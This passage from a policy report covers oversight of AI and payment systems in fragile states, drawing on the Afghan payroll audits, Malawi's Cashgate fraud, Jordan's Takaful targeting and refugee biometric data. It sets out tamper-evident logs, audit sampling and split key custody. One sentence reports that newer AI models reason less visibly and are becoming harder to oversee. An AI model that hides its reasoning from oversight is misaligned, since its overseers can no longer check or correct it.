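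For years the United States paid the wages of Afghan soldiers without knowing how many there were. Some existed only on paper so that others could collect their pay. Soldiers without bank accounts were paid in cash by "trusted agents", government employees who withdrew the money from a bank. Corrupt agents kept some of it.

In March 2016 the American military command that funded the Afghan forces hired Netlinks, a Virginia firm, to build the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, which would hold a record for every soldier and police officer and calculate their pay from attendance. The contract required the system to link to the government's accounts, and to the interior ministry's biometric database so that nobody could add an invented soldier. It also required a monthly search for duplicate identity numbers.

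The US Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of the Planning for and Implementation of the Afghan Personnel and Pay System* (2019) found that the command had paid $26.2 million by December 2018, including $15.2 million for items on which the firm's work did not meet the contract. Neither link existed. Clerks typed in biometric numbers by hand, and the auditors found that the system had accepted a fake one. Officials at the command knew that the firm could not build the links, which they blamed on the Afghan databases, but they told the contracting office in monthly reports that the firm was building and testing them. The design documents and the plan for transferring the system to the Afghans, both due within four months of the contract, did not exist. The command agreed with all the recommendations, which included checking the records against the biometric database, and began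 those checks a year later.

By June 2021 the payroll system had cost $64.8 million. *DOD's Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022), a report by SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, examined 175,195 records and found 7,100 duplicate national identity numbers and 1,009 impossible ones, such as "X" or a row of zeros. One record listed a soldier as having joined the army in 2050. In a single week's data, 7,714 records had a biometric number that did not appear in the biometric database, and the US-led command had paid at least $11.3 million to the people in those records. The command signed an agreement in February 2021 to link the payroll system to the database, but the link was unfinished when the Afghan government fell that August.

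The auditors questioned $232 million of salary payments. The command had calculated $191.9 million of this outside the system. In November 2019, for example, its staff multiplied an average of $487.79 by 180,000 soldiers to cover two months' wages. The remaining $40.1 million was paid in excess of the totals in the system's reports. The questioned money was not necessarily stolen, and much of it may have reached real soldiers. But when the auditors compared the payroll with bank records for nine months of 2020, they found nearly $55 million in wages that had not reached the soldiers who earned them.

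Even correctly calculated payments could be altered before they reached the bank. The defence ministry sent its payment lists to the finance ministry, which passed them on. American officials told the auditors that the finance ministry could alter the entries, and that this was "really undetectable as long as the bottom line funding numbers remained the same". The Afghan ministries said they had to correct the system's calculations to fit Afghan law, but the American officials called this false.

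The Defense Department disputed much of the audit. It replied that such systems take years of correction and that the US Army was still improving its own. Its officials attributed payments to unlisted units to ordinary changes in the army's list of posts, and thought the audit exaggerated the errors. They argued that the system had reduced corruption by calculating what each soldier should be paid. They saw the greatest risk afterwards, when the money passed through Afghan government accounts, and the government fell while they were preparing to pay soldiers directly. They also reported that a biometric check had removed more than 20,000 people from the system, and that the pandemic had stopped them from counting soldiers in person. SIGAR answered that these explanations added context but did not change its findings. The department gave SIGAR no documents to support several of its claims,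 including the 20,000 removals.

The command had the power to catch much of this. Under a 2017 agreement, it could inspect the treasury's main account, get monthly bank reports on salaries paid, and withhold money until the Afghan government met its conditions. Officials responsible for the payroll did not know they could see the account. The department acknowledged that the command had too few people, that they lacked experience with such contracts, and that they rotated in and out of the country. The controls were therefore in the hands of foreigners who rarely stayed long enough to learn what they were. Only the unpaid soldier was sure to notice that his wages were missing, and the command's staff told the auditors that it was up to him to report it.

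An Afghan auditor with the same rights might have used them for longer, but would also have needed protection. American officials said the Afghan side had delayed the link to the accounts because it would have removed "the most productive corruption stream" in the pay process.

### Deleted entries in Malawi

Malawi's government ran its own payment system, and in 2013 insiders used it to steal about $32 million in a theft known as Cashgate. The government had adopted the software in 2005 on the advice of the World Bank and other partners, according to Harvard's *Malawi's Cashgate Scandal* (2025), and bought it through Soft-Tech, a Tanzanian consultancy.

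Baker Tilly's *Report on Fraud and Mismanagement of Malawi Government Finances* (2014), a forensic audit by a British accounting firm, describes how the fraud worked. Someone used the government's accounting system to enter a payment to a company that had supplied nothing. The system printed a cheque, and the company banked it and withdrew the cash, often within days. Someone then deleted the entry, so the government's books no longer showed the payment.

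Soft-Tech found 598 deleted lines, which made up 151 transactions. All the deletions came from four user accounts, whose holders had been given full administrator rights by the IT administrator. Staff commonly shared passwords, so the auditors could not tell whether the account holders had made the deletions themselves. Of the 598 lines, 259 were deleted between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., but nobody ran a report that would have shown activity at those hours.

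The thieves could delete entries from the payment system but not from the central bank's records. Baker Tilly examined 368,526 transactions in those records, obtained images of the cheques and matched them to the gaps in the government's books. The Accountant General's department could have done a simpler version of this every month by comparing its books with its bank statements. It had not done so since April 2012 because its accountants believed they could do it only inside the payment system. A clerk checking a printed statement against the books by hand would have found cheques with no matching entry.

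Local staff nevertheless noticed the theft first, during a routine review of a budget report. The Accountant General who took up the post in June 2013 identified the deleted records within five months, before the foreign auditors came.

Baker Tilly attributed the deletions to people who bypassed the controls, not to a software fault. That is fair, but any system has an administrator, and a dishonest or careless one can give others permission to delete records. A log is therefore reliable only to the extent that the people whose actions it records cannot alter it.

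The contract for an AI system can give the ministry a right to the logs, but the logs also have to be kept where neither the supplier's engineers nor the officials who launched the system can edit them. The application can send a copy of each entry, as it is made, to a second store held by the national audit office, a university or the central bank.

Two cheap checks then protect the store. Every evening, software can turn the day's log into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The ministry's IT officer texts the code to the audit office, which can recalculate it months later to check whether the log has changed. A hash can't reveal entries that the application never wrote, so the owner of the system also compares the log with a count that someone else keeps. If Meta bills the ministry for 100,000 WhatsApp replies and the log holds 96,000, the supplier must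 account for the missing 4,000. Auditors should also copy the logs themselves. When Baker Tilly repeated an extraction of bank data under its own supervision, some transactions and balances differed from those the central bank had first supplied.

A log of a model's answers is more useful than a log of the reasoning it writes out first, because that reasoning is becoming a less complete record. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are becoming harder to oversee.

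### An owner and a weekly sample

A local staff member then has to read the log. The routine below is for the fictional ministry's chatbot, which answers 100,000 questions about benefits a month, in three languages.

The ministry should first name an owner and a deputy in writing. The owner should be a civil servant who can turn the chatbot off without asking anyone. Naming an owner is not enough. Malawi's treasury rules made the officer who approved a wrong payment personally liable, but Baker Tilly knew of no case in which the government had enforced this, and junior staff could not challenge certain senior staff. The owner should therefore send a one-page report each week to someone outside the unit, such as the ministry's internal auditor.

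Each week an officer from another unit draws answers at random from the log, and markers who know the rules and the language judge them. The number of answers depends on how rare an error the ministry wants to catch. If a share *p* of all answers is wrong, the chance that one random answer is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* random answers are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The ministry wants that second chance to be 5 percent or less, so that it has at least a 95 percent chance of seeing an error:

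n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If 5 percent of the chatbot's answers are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one wrong answer. If 1 percent are wrong, the sample must be 299. The chatbot's budget is based on a marker checking 60 answers a day, or one every eight minutes, so the smaller sample takes one person a day and the larger one a working week. Because the chatbot works in three languages and each needs its own sample, the ministry needs three days of marking a week to catch a 5 percent error rate and fifteen to catch a 1 percent rate.

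Most ministries can manage the smaller sample, and they can combine the weekly samples as long as the model and its instructions have not changed. After six weeks a marker has judged 354 answers in each language, more than the 299 needed.

By the same arithmetic, checking the Afghan payroll for duplicates would have taken little work. About 4 percent of the records had a duplicate identity number. A clerk who picked 59 records at random and searched the full list for each identity number would have had a 91 percent chance of finding at least one duplicate.

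A sample of 59 still misses a lot:

- **Small groups.** If one district sends 2 percent of the questions and the chatbot gets all of them wrong, there is a 30 percent chance that the week's sample contains none of them. The officer should add ten answers from a different small group each week.
- **Misheard questions.** When speech recognition turns a question into a different one, the log shows a good answer to something nobody asked. Markers have to listen to some of the recordings.
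- **People who gave up.** A claimant who could not get through leaves no entry.
- **Wrong records.** A system that reads a claimant's file can reason correctly from a false address or income, and nothing in the log will look odd.

### Limits that trigger a pause

Before launch, the ministry also has to decide how many errors will stop the service. Any limit carries some chance of stopping a good system or letting a bad one continue. For a weekly sample of 59, those chances are as follows.

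| Pause if the sample has at least | Chance of a pause if 1% of answers are harmful | If 5% are harmful | If 10% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 harmful answer | 45% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 2 harmful answers | 12% | 80% | 98% |
| 3 harmful answers | 2% | 57% | 94% |

A limit of one harmful answer would shut down a fairly good chatbot nearly every other week, and staff would soon ignore the rule. A limit of three would stop it by chance about once a year, but in four weeks out of ten it would miss a system that gives 5 percent harmful answers. A stepped rule works better. After one harmful answer, the owner finds and corrects the cause. After two, the markers immediately judge another 59 answers. After three, the owner turns off the chatbot in that language the same day and restarts it only after a new test, with the reason in writing.

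In these figures, a 1 percent rate counts as tolerable and a 5 percent rate does not. The ministry should set its own thresholds based on how many people its clerks misadvise without the chatbot and what happens to those people.

Staff can pause an AI system only if they can still do the work by hand, and they lose that skill quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who used AI to find growths during bowel examinations. When working without the AI, the doctors found growths in 28 percent of examinations before it was introduced and 22 percent a few months after. Other things may have changed in those months, but doctors practise a great deal, and a benefits clerk who has relied on AI answers for two years has probably lost more skill.

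Each office can therefore work from the printed rules one day a month, with the chatbot turned off for staff. If an officer marks a few of that day's answers, the ministry also learns whether clerks now do better or worse than the chatbot. The manual method needs checks too. After Cashgate, Malawi closed its payment system for a time and wrote cheques by hand. Baker Tilly had not examined those cheques and recommended a comprehensive audit of them.

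### When the checkers trust the machine

People tend to stop checking a machine that is usually right, and they do the same with human colleagues. In Baker Tilly's sample, Malawi's Assistant Accountant General signed 240 cheques worth 40 billion kwacha between March and September 2013, including 28 for payments that someone later deleted. The Assistant Accountant General told the auditors that another review was unnecessary because two other people had already reviewed each payment. If the earlier signatories reasoned the same way, nobody reviewed the payments, even though three people signed.

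In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience judged about 80 percent of the scans correctly when the rating was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced judged 20 percent correctly and the most experienced 46 percent. The experiment was small, but its participants were specialists in the task. A clerk on a temporary contract, checking an AI system's answers in her second language, is unlikely to be better at rejecting wrong ones.

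Distrust of AI can do as much harm as overtrust. The Kenyan clinicians in Penda's trial ignored most of the AI's sound warnings. A ministry can't assume its markers have either fault, so it has to measure how well they check the AI's output.

The officer who draws the sample can slip five deliberately wrong answers into each marker's weekly pile. Suppose a marker catches 30 of the 50 planted over ten weeks, or 60 percent. If the marker catches real errors at the same rate, and 5 percent of the chatbot's answers are wrong, the chance of catching at least one error in a sample of 59 is 83 percent, compared with 95 percent for a marker who misses nothing. Raising it to 95 percent would take a sample of 99. The planted errors also keep the work interesting, since every pile contains something to find. For ten of the answers, the marker should write down what the rules say before seeing the chatbot's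 reply.

| Weekly task | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the log with Meta's count and send the codes to the audit office | The owner | 1 |
| Draw the sample and plant the errors | An officer from another unit | 2 |
| Mark 64 answers in each of three languages | One marker per language | 26 |
| Read again every answer marked as wrong | A benefits officer | 3 |
| Deal with complaints and appeals | A benefits officer | 6 |
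| Decide on changes and write the weekly page | The owner | 2 |
| **Total** | | **40** |

The marking time follows from the budget, but the other hours are assumptions. Together they come to one full-time post, spread over several people. Marking alone would add about $5,000 a year to the chatbot's $66,800 running cost. A ministry that can't afford it could check one language a week in turn, but it may then discover a fault three weeks late.

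### Appeals and Jordan's poverty score

When a system decides who gets money, the people it turns down are the best source of information about its mistakes. Whether they come forward depends on what the ministry tells them. In 2019 Jordan, which is not on the World Bank's list of fragile states, launched a cash transfer programme called Takaful with the Bank's support. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the National Aid Fund, which runs the programme, chooses recipients.

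The fund first excludes households that don't meet basic conditions, such as being headed by a Jordanian citizen. It then uses a formula to estimate the income and wealth of the rest from 57 indicators, including household size, housing, livestock, and electricity and water use. Much of the data comes from 37 government agencies. The fund ranks the households by estimated poverty and pays the poorest first until the places run out. It tells the others, by text message or online, that they are "not among the poorest".

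The indicators can give a misleading picture of a family's poverty. A poor family may use more electricity because its flat is badly insulated. Owning an old car lowers a family's chances of receiving aid, although one family in Tafilah, among the poorest parts of the country, used theirs to fetch water. The formula counts only Jordanian citizens as household members, so a Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and children counts as a family of one. Abdelhameed, a coffee shop worker who earned 250 dinars a month, spent more than he earned, but the website accepted his form only after he reported expenses no higher than his income.

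Human Rights Watch interviewed 70 people, including 36 applicants or families, and read posts in two Facebook groups. These sources are enough to show what kinds of error occur, but not how often.

The World Bank replied that Takaful was among the most redistributive and cost-effective programmes in Jordan, and that technology could not replace contact between institutions and people. The fund replied that the only indicators that exclude a family by themselves are a car less than five years old and a business worth at least 3,000 dinars. It also said that applicants may report expenses about 20 percent above their income, and that they can apply online, at its branches or through mobile centres. It refused to publish the full list of indicators or their weights, calling them internal and "constantly changing".

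People who know the formula can hide a car, which is a reason to keep it secret, but about 80 percent of the data on each form comes from government registers, which applicants can't easily alter. The fund could also tell each family what counted most in its own case without publishing every weight. When a formula changes constantly, a family's rank may fall even though nothing in its life has changed, so the log has to show which version ranked the family and on what data.

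A useful notice would tell the applicant her place in the queue and the last place the money covered. It would list the facts that lowered her chances most, such as the year of her car and the number of people in her home. It would also give the deadline for objecting, an office where she can object in person, and the name of the official who must reply.

That notice would also separate complaints about false facts from complaints about too few places, which the phrase "not among the poorest" combines. In the first half of 2022 more than 400,000 Jordanian households applied for 120,000 places, so at least 280,000 would have got nothing even under a perfect formula. An appeal can correct a false fact, but it can't create more places. If 5 percent of those 280,000 households appealed and each case took an hour, the fund would need about eight full-time officials. An appeals officer also needs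 the power to override the formula, since running the same data through it again would give the same answer.

The families who never appeal probably have the least time, schooling and internet access. The fund already visits some homes to verify details, so it could also visit 59 rejected households picked at random. This would take one official six weeks at two visits a day. If 5 percent of all rejections were wrong, the visits would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

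The fund used to set the size of each Takaful payment by the formula, but dropped this after people complained that it was arbitrary and confusing. In 2023 the Bank was reviewing the formula with the fund and expected to disclose the results that July. Jordan has since passed a data protection law, which took effect in March 2024. But Takaful's basic design stayed the same, and in February 2024 CHRGJ (2024), a human rights centre at New York University, still described it as an automated programme and listed similar ones in Mauritania, Iraq, Lebanon and elsewhere.

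Human Rights Watch would abolish the ranking and pay everyone in a category, such as all children or all old people. It cites an estimate that a modest package would cost Jordan 280 million dinars in its first year, less than 1 percent of GDP. A universal payment requires a birth certificate instead of 57 indicators, so there is much less to oversee. The Bank considers targeting the cheaper way to help the poor when money is short. The choice is hardest for fragile states with little money, but they should count markers, home visits and appeals officers as costs of targeting.

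### AI that nobody approved

None of these checks covers a clerk who pastes a claimant's letter into a free chatbot on her own phone. The World Bank researchers who surveyed 60 governments warn that this "shadow AI" is a growing risk, because officials get access to the tools faster than governments write rules for them. Richer countries have the problem too, since about a third of upper-middle- and high-income governments reported that their internal AI use still consisted of ad hoc tasks by individual officials.

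The true share may be higher because the survey asked digital agencies, ministries and managers of government information systems, who can report only the use they know about.

Officials tend to use whatever works, so a ban on unapproved AI also needs an approved tool. Baker Tilly found heavy use of personal Gmail and Yahoo accounts in Malawi's government, which could not easily trace them. It recommended barring them from official business as soon as possible, and noted that the payment system already had its own internal mail. For AI, the ministry would first open an account that staff can use on their phones and that writes to the ministry's log. It would then issue one page of rules. These might forbid staff from entering names or identity numbers anywhere else, and require them to mark any letter that AI drafted.

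The ministry can estimate how common hidden use is with a survey that protects the people answering. Each official secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer "yes" whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly whether they have used an unapproved tool that month. Nobody can tell from a "yes" whether that official used one, but if 60 percent answer "yes", the true share is about 2 × 60 − 100, or 20 percent. The coin adds noise, so even with 400 answers the estimate could be out by about 10 points either way.

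### When the ministry is the danger

The weekly routine works only if the ministry wants to know about its errors. In Afghanistan and Malawi, some insiders did not. A ministry can also use a working system against the public. Marwa Fatafta of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Human Rights Watch that Jordan's government could use the data in benefit applications to punish people who protest. A data protection bill then before parliament would have put a minister in charge of the supervisory board and given the security agencies seats on it.

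The national auditor is the natural choice for outside oversight, but Malawi's case shows the limits of the office as well as its value. Seven banks refused Baker Tilly's requests for records. Five complied after the Auditor General issued subpoenas, and one insisted on a court order. According to amaBhungane's *Malawi's commercial banks' role in Cashgate must be investigated*, the audit office complained that some banks had chased its own staff away, and a parliamentary committee called for penalties. In Nyasa Times' *Malawi justifies hiring of UK auditors Baker Tilly on Cashgate*, the Auditor General said that Malawi had few skilled IT auditors and no money to pay them for the job, while Britain would cover the foreign firm's costs.

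This was a good division of labour. The money and skills came from abroad, but the legal power and the final report belonged to a Malawian office. But that office had failed to point out that nobody was reconciling the government's bank accounts, and had not been auditing the ministries' separate accounts. A donor that pays for an AI system can also fund one trained person at the audit office and a login to the second copy of the log, through a grant the audited ministry doesn't control. That person could check several ministries' systems, since the sampling is the same for all.

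Courts and parliaments can force officials to answer, but somebody has to bring them the case. Legal aid groups and associations of claimants can combine cases that look too minor on their own. Liberia's legislators found the defects in the identity concession because they could read the contract. A court hearing a claimant's appeal against a score similarly needs the log entry for that score, the version of the formula used and an official who can explain both.

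Journalists can publish what officials hold back. Baker Tilly's audit left out the names of people and companies to protect the prosecutions. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Malawi 'theft' balloons to R540m* (2015), reporters obtained a further audit a year later that put the suspect payments at 24 billion kwacha or more, nearly twice the first estimate. That total included payments outside the audit's scope and money that was only "at risk", so it was higher than the amount the auditors had established as theft. If an AI system's error rates were published, reporters would not have to wait for a leak.

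Regional bodies can help when no domestic office is independent. In 2020 the court of ECOWAS, the West African bloc, ruled that Togo had violated freedom of expression by shutting down the internet during protests. Citizens of member states can go to that court without first exhausting their options in national courts. But governments can leave the bloc, as Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger did in January 2025, and their citizens lost this route when they may have needed it most. AFROSAI-E, an association of audit offices in English-speaking Africa, already trains auditors, and a small shared team of AI specialists would suit countries that can't keep their own.

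The Afghan payroll shows that donors are poorly placed to monitor a system permanently, but they can require the ministry to publish its weekly page, a practice that can continue after they leave. The page gives the number of answers checked, the harmful ones found, the pauses and the appeals upheld. The ministry could falsify these figures, but the audit office can recount them from its own copy of the log. If the page stops appearing, any journalist or opposition member can see that the checks may have stopped too, and ask why.

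## Protecting personal data if the government falls

The records auditors use to check a system can also help a hostile ruler identify people to arrest. A payroll lists the people who worked for the old government, and an identity register names their relatives. Foreign donors paid for both kinds of system in Afghanistan, and in August 2021 the Taliban took over the ministries that ran them.

### What the Taliban inherited

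In March 2022 Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* described six systems that private companies had built with foreign help. Human Rights Watch interviewed 12 Afghans who knew the systems, including six judges, and ten foreign researchers, UN staff and American officers.

| System | What it held | Evidence of Taliban access |
|---|---|---|
| National identity register (e-Tazkira) | Fingerprints, iris scans, ethnicity, religion, profession, father's and grandfather's names | Strong: the Taliban now issue the cards |
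| American military biometric database | Biometrics of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | Partial: captured handheld devices store some records |
| Afghan police and army biometric database | Biometrics of soldiers and police | Unknown |
| Army and police payroll | Addresses, relatives, character witnesses | Contradictory accounts |
| Intelligence service payroll | Similar details of its staff | One unnamed former official's account |
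| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, addresses and cars | Judges' testimony, mostly indirect |

Afghanistan's identity register is the clearest case. Taliban authorities say more than 18.3 million electronic ID cards have been issued, including over 827,000 in a recent six-month period (Rahmati, 2026, *More Than 800,000 Electronic ID Cards Distributed in Afghanistan*). They could hardly issue the cards without the register.

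The Intercept reported in August 2021 that the Taliban had also captured American handheld scanners. Two American soldiers told Human Rights Watch that such a device could store several thousand profiles, including which American agency a person worked for. Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases* summarises an MIT Technology Review investigation, which found that the devices gave only limited access and that most of the data sat on secure remote servers. But the profiles on one device are enough to endanger a district. In 2022 the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, bought used American military scanners online and found the names, photographs and biometrics of 2,632 people on one of them.

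Outsiders worried most about the army and police payroll, which held about half a million records with some 40 details in each. A UN employee told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had "unfettered access to every government system". But a former government adviser said that ministry staff had lost access a week before Kabul fell, and that technology officers believed the Americans had taken the servers abroad. Neither account has been firmly confirmed, and the US government gave no substantive answer. The payroll had not been fully linked to the biometric database, which made fraud easier but may also have left the Taliban with less data to find.

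### How much harm the data did

The Taliban did try to use biometrics. A former military commander said that they held him for 12 days in November 2021, scanned his fingers and eyes with an American device, and told him they would kill him if the scan proved he had been a soldier. It found no match. A judge said that Taliban members looked for her at her mother's house, an address she believed only the Supreme Court system held. Other judges heard second-hand, through a Telegram group, that a colleague had been identified by his fingerprints while renewing his passport.

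Larger counts show that the Taliban attacked former officials, but not how the Taliban found them. According to *Motives and victim profiles*, from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), the UN recorded 800 human rights violations against former officials and security staff between August 2021 and June 2023. Personal feuds and tribal disputes played a part, and neighbours often knew who had been a policeman. A database probably matters more for finding people who have moved to a city where nobody knows them.

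The British government later had to judge how much another leaked list could add to the danger Afghans already faced. In 2022 an official at its defence ministry accidentally shared the details of more than 18,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. A court order kept the leak secret until July 2025, when the High Court lifted it after a review for the ministry concluded that the Taliban probably already had the key information (UK Judiciary, 2025). A minister told MPs that Paul Rimmer, the retired official who wrote the review, thought data the Taliban had inherited from the old government "would already enable them" to find people (Westminster Brief).

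However, when the charity Refugee Legal Support surveyed 350 people affected by the leak, 21 said it had led to the killing of a relative in Afghanistan, according to EUAA's *Persons formerly affiliated with foreign forces*. They may be wrong about the cause, and people who had suffered were probably more likely to answer. But the British government was closing an expensive resettlement scheme, so it had a reason to prefer a low estimate.

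Storing data abroad did not make it safe. Markson (2026), in *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find*, reports that a parliamentary committee blamed the system for the breach, rather than one careless official. By August 2026, Britain had leaked the data of Afghan allies 50 times in five years, according to Rahmati (2026), in *Personal Data of Afghan Allies to Britain Leaked for 50th Time*.

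The danger was foreseeable years before 2021. Journalists had reported in 2016 and 2017 that Taliban fighters were scanning bus passengers' fingerprints and killing those they identified as members of the security forces. A technical review that President Ashraf Ghani ordered in 2015 had raised concerns about the security of the identity register. Some Afghans protected themselves by hiding their jobs. A deputy commander registered as a farmer, and five judges left out their profession.

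### Yemen and the Rohingya

In June 2019 the UN's World Food Programme suspended food aid in Sana'a, Yemen's capital. The agency wanted to register recipients' biometrics to prevent food from being diverted, but the Houthi movement, which controls the city, had not agreed. The suspension affected 850,000 people, although the agency kept feeding malnourished children and pregnant and nursing mothers. Press reports described the dispute as one over who would control the data, which had not yet been collected. The two sides reached a deal that August and distribution restarted.

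Both sides had reasonable arguments, but the families who lost their rations had no say. The agency could not account for its deliveries, and diverted food leaves hungry people with nothing. A movement at war, however, may well fear a foreign body that holds the fingerprints of the people it governs.

A different design could have narrowed the dispute. Under the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2019 biometrics policy, an aid recipient can keep their fingerprint data on a card, and the organisation holds no central database. The card proves that the person collecting food is its owner. It can't reveal that someone has registered under two names, because that requires comparing everyone's prints. An agency worried about double registration could compare the prints once, put them on the cards and delete the database, but it couldn't check newcomers this way afterwards.

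The Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority from Myanmar, faced a greater risk because their data went to the government they had fled. From June 2018, Bangladesh and UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, jointly registered the refugees in Bangladeshi camps and gave them cards they needed to get food and health care. Bangladesh sent Myanmar lists totalling at least 830,000 names, with photographs and thumbprints, so that Myanmar could decide who was eligible to return. UNHCR said it had no part in drawing up the lists, but acknowledged that those from 2019 on used data it had gathered.

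Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees for *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021), and 23 said that staff had not asked whether Myanmar could have their data. Refugees received a printed receipt with a box for this question, but it was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. One of the three noticed after leaving that someone had ticked "yes" for him. The one man who remembered being asked thought he would lose his card if he refused.

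UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) disputes this. It says staff asked refugees a separate question about Myanmar, counselled them in their own languages, and confirmed their consent at least twice. It also says that families who refused kept the same services.

The interviews can't show how many people staff failed to ask, because the interviewees weren't a typical sample. Myanmar had cleared about 5 percent of the names for return, and those included 21 of the 24 interviewees. The receipt is stronger evidence, because refugees can't correct a form they can't read. UNHCR acknowledged that a fuller explanation might have helped some people, and that it had not carried out the full assessment of data risks that its own policy requires. It did not say how many families had refused. If almost none did, even though people in the camps had protested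 against the registration, that would suggest few understood the choice.

All 21 refugees went into hiding because they feared Bangladesh would send them back to Myanmar. Bangladesh forced nobody to return, and UNHCR said it had found no harm from sharing the data. But nobody can take the data back. When Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, it gained control of the lists that the previous government had received. By July 2026, Myanmar had verified 308,797 of 828,824 names and labelled 4,241 people as involved in terrorism, according to Reuters' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* (2026).

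More of Bangladesh's government is now gaining access to the refugees' data. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists seven government bodies that will be able to use it through a new database, including the Election Commission, which wants to keep Rohingya off the voter roll. Refusing the data processing "may lead to deregistration" and the loss of aid. Bangladesh has assured UNHCR that it will not pass the data to Myanmar, but the refugees have no way to check.

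### What AI adds to the danger

Most of the Afghan systems held facts that officials had asked for, but a chatbot also collects what people volunteer. Someone may ask whether she will lose her allowance if she leaves her husband, or whether a deserter's family can claim a pension. At 100,000 questions a month, the invented ministry's chatbot would hold 3.6 million after three years. If it answers by WhatsApp, each question comes with a phone number. Voice messages are worse, because software can recognise a speaker from a recording.

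Scoring systems create new information about people. A welfare agency may score households for fraud risk, and a successor government may treat the high scorers as disloyal families. Once someone copies a score without the data behind it, the household can't show that it was wrong. The 4,241 Rohingya whom Myanmar labelled as terrorists have a similar problem disproving the label.

AI also makes old records easier to search. Ordinary software can match two databases that share an identity number, but a language model can also read scanned letters, allow for different spellings of a name, and connect the "farmer" in one register with the officer in another. A false profession would therefore protect the deputy commander less today than it did in 2021. Matching errors also put people with nothing to hide at risk. If a tool wrongly flags one person in 1,000, a search of 18.3 million cardholders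 would produce about 18,300 false matches.

Training can leave personal data inside a model. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 passages that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had memorised from its training text, including names, phone numbers and addresses. If a ministry tunes a model on a claimant's file, deleting the file does not remove what the model memorised from it. The ministry would have to delete every copy of that model and tune a new one without the file. It is safer to tune only on invented cases and keep real files in a separate store that the model can search. The search index also contains copies of the text, so the ministry has to delete the claimant's data there too.

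### Deciding what to keep

The ministry should first ask what the worst plausible successor government could do with each item of data it plans to store. Human Rights Watch recommends making this kind of assessment before building such a system, and updating the assessment as the security situation changes. The Red Cross's *Handbook on Data Protection in Humanitarian Action* (third edition, 2024) also calls for an impact assessment. It warns that consent is often a weak basis for collecting data from people who depend on aid, because they can't really refuse. The *Operational Guidance on Data Responsibility in Humanitarian Action* (2023), from the UN-led Inter-Agency Standing Committee, asks organisations to agree which data are sensitive in a given country and to set dates for destroying them.

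People at risk should take part, because they know which details would identify them. A judge, for example, would have warned against recording her car's number plate. The result for the benefits chatbot might look like this.

| Data | What a hostile successor could do | The ministry's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number attached to a question | Trace the person who asked | Replace the number with a random code after seven days |
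| Voice recording | Recognise the speaker | Delete it once software has transcribed it, except the weekly sample, which goes after marking |
| Reason for a benefit, such as a husband's death in the army | List military families | Keep it apart from the payment list, which needs only a name, an amount and an account |
| Fraud or poverty score | Use it as a blacklist | Delete it when the time for appeals ends |
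| Weekly error counts | Nothing | Keep and publish them |

Separate storage helps only if no single office can open all the records. Staff in Afghanistan's regional offices could open only their own region's identity records, but authorised staff in Kabul could open them all. This restriction would have limited the damage from losing a province, but it gave no protection once the Taliban held the capital.

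Deleting data on a schedule leaves less of it at risk. If the ministry deletes the text of each question after 90 days, it will hold about 300,000 of them instead of 3.6 million. It can keep the entries for open appeals longer. This barely affects the auditors, who mark their sample within a week.

Deleting an entry also changes the daily code that protects the log from tampering. Software can solve this by calculating a code for each entry and then a daily code from the list of entry codes. The ministry can later delete an entry's text but keep its code, so an auditor can still check the remaining entries. Each entry should include a random number, or someone could guess a short message and test the guess against the code. An audit office that keeps a second copy must delete entries on the same dates, and so must the supplier, who may hold copies under the contract's data export clauses.

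A rehearsal shows whether deletion works. An officer adds ten invented people to the live system, waits a month for the backups to run, then orders their deletion and searches every copy for their names. Any that remain are likely to be in spreadsheets on clerks' laptops or files in the supplier's test environment. The officer should also time the exercise, because a deletion that needs a committee and a foreign engineer may not finish before the government falls. In Afghanistan, Kabul fell nine days after the first provincial capital.

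### Who should hold the switch

The hardest choice is whether someone outside the country should be able to lock the data. If the former adviser's account of the Afghan payroll is right, American officials locked it a week before Kabul fell and may have saved lives. If Afghan staff had controlled the lock, they could have been threatened. Human Rights Watch was told that the Taliban ordered a court administrator to hand over his password, and detained two senior employees of a company to force the company to maintain a system.

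But a donor could use the same switch against a legitimate government in a dispute over money or policy, or because a programme has ended. Kenya has already lost access to health records after an outside decision. Even when an armed group does take over, ordinary people still need papers and pensions. McConvey (2026) reports in *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers* that millions of Afghans who have returned from abroad struggle to get identity cards. Destroying the register in 2021 would have made this harder. After a coup, donors may also disagree for months about whether the new rulers are legitimate.

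Split custody is meant to prevent anyone from having sole control of the data. The ministry encrypts the data, which makes them unreadable without a secret key, and divides the key among several holders. Adi Shamir, an Israeli cryptographer, published the usual method in 1979. It encodes the key in a curve and gives each holder one point on it. Holders who combine enough points can reconstruct the curve and recover the key. A straight line takes two points, and a more complicated curve takes more. Anyone with too few points learns nothing about the key, because every possible key still fits those points.

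No way of dividing the key removes the dilemma. If the holders inside the country can open the data together, so can a group that captures all of them. If they also need holders abroad, those holders can block the government by refusing. Planners can only choose how likely each of these failures is.

Suppose three holders are inside the country, for example the ministry, the audit office and the bar association, and three are outside, each in a different country. Assume that all three inside holders cooperate, willingly or under threat, and that each outside holder independently has a one in ten chance of making the wrong decision.

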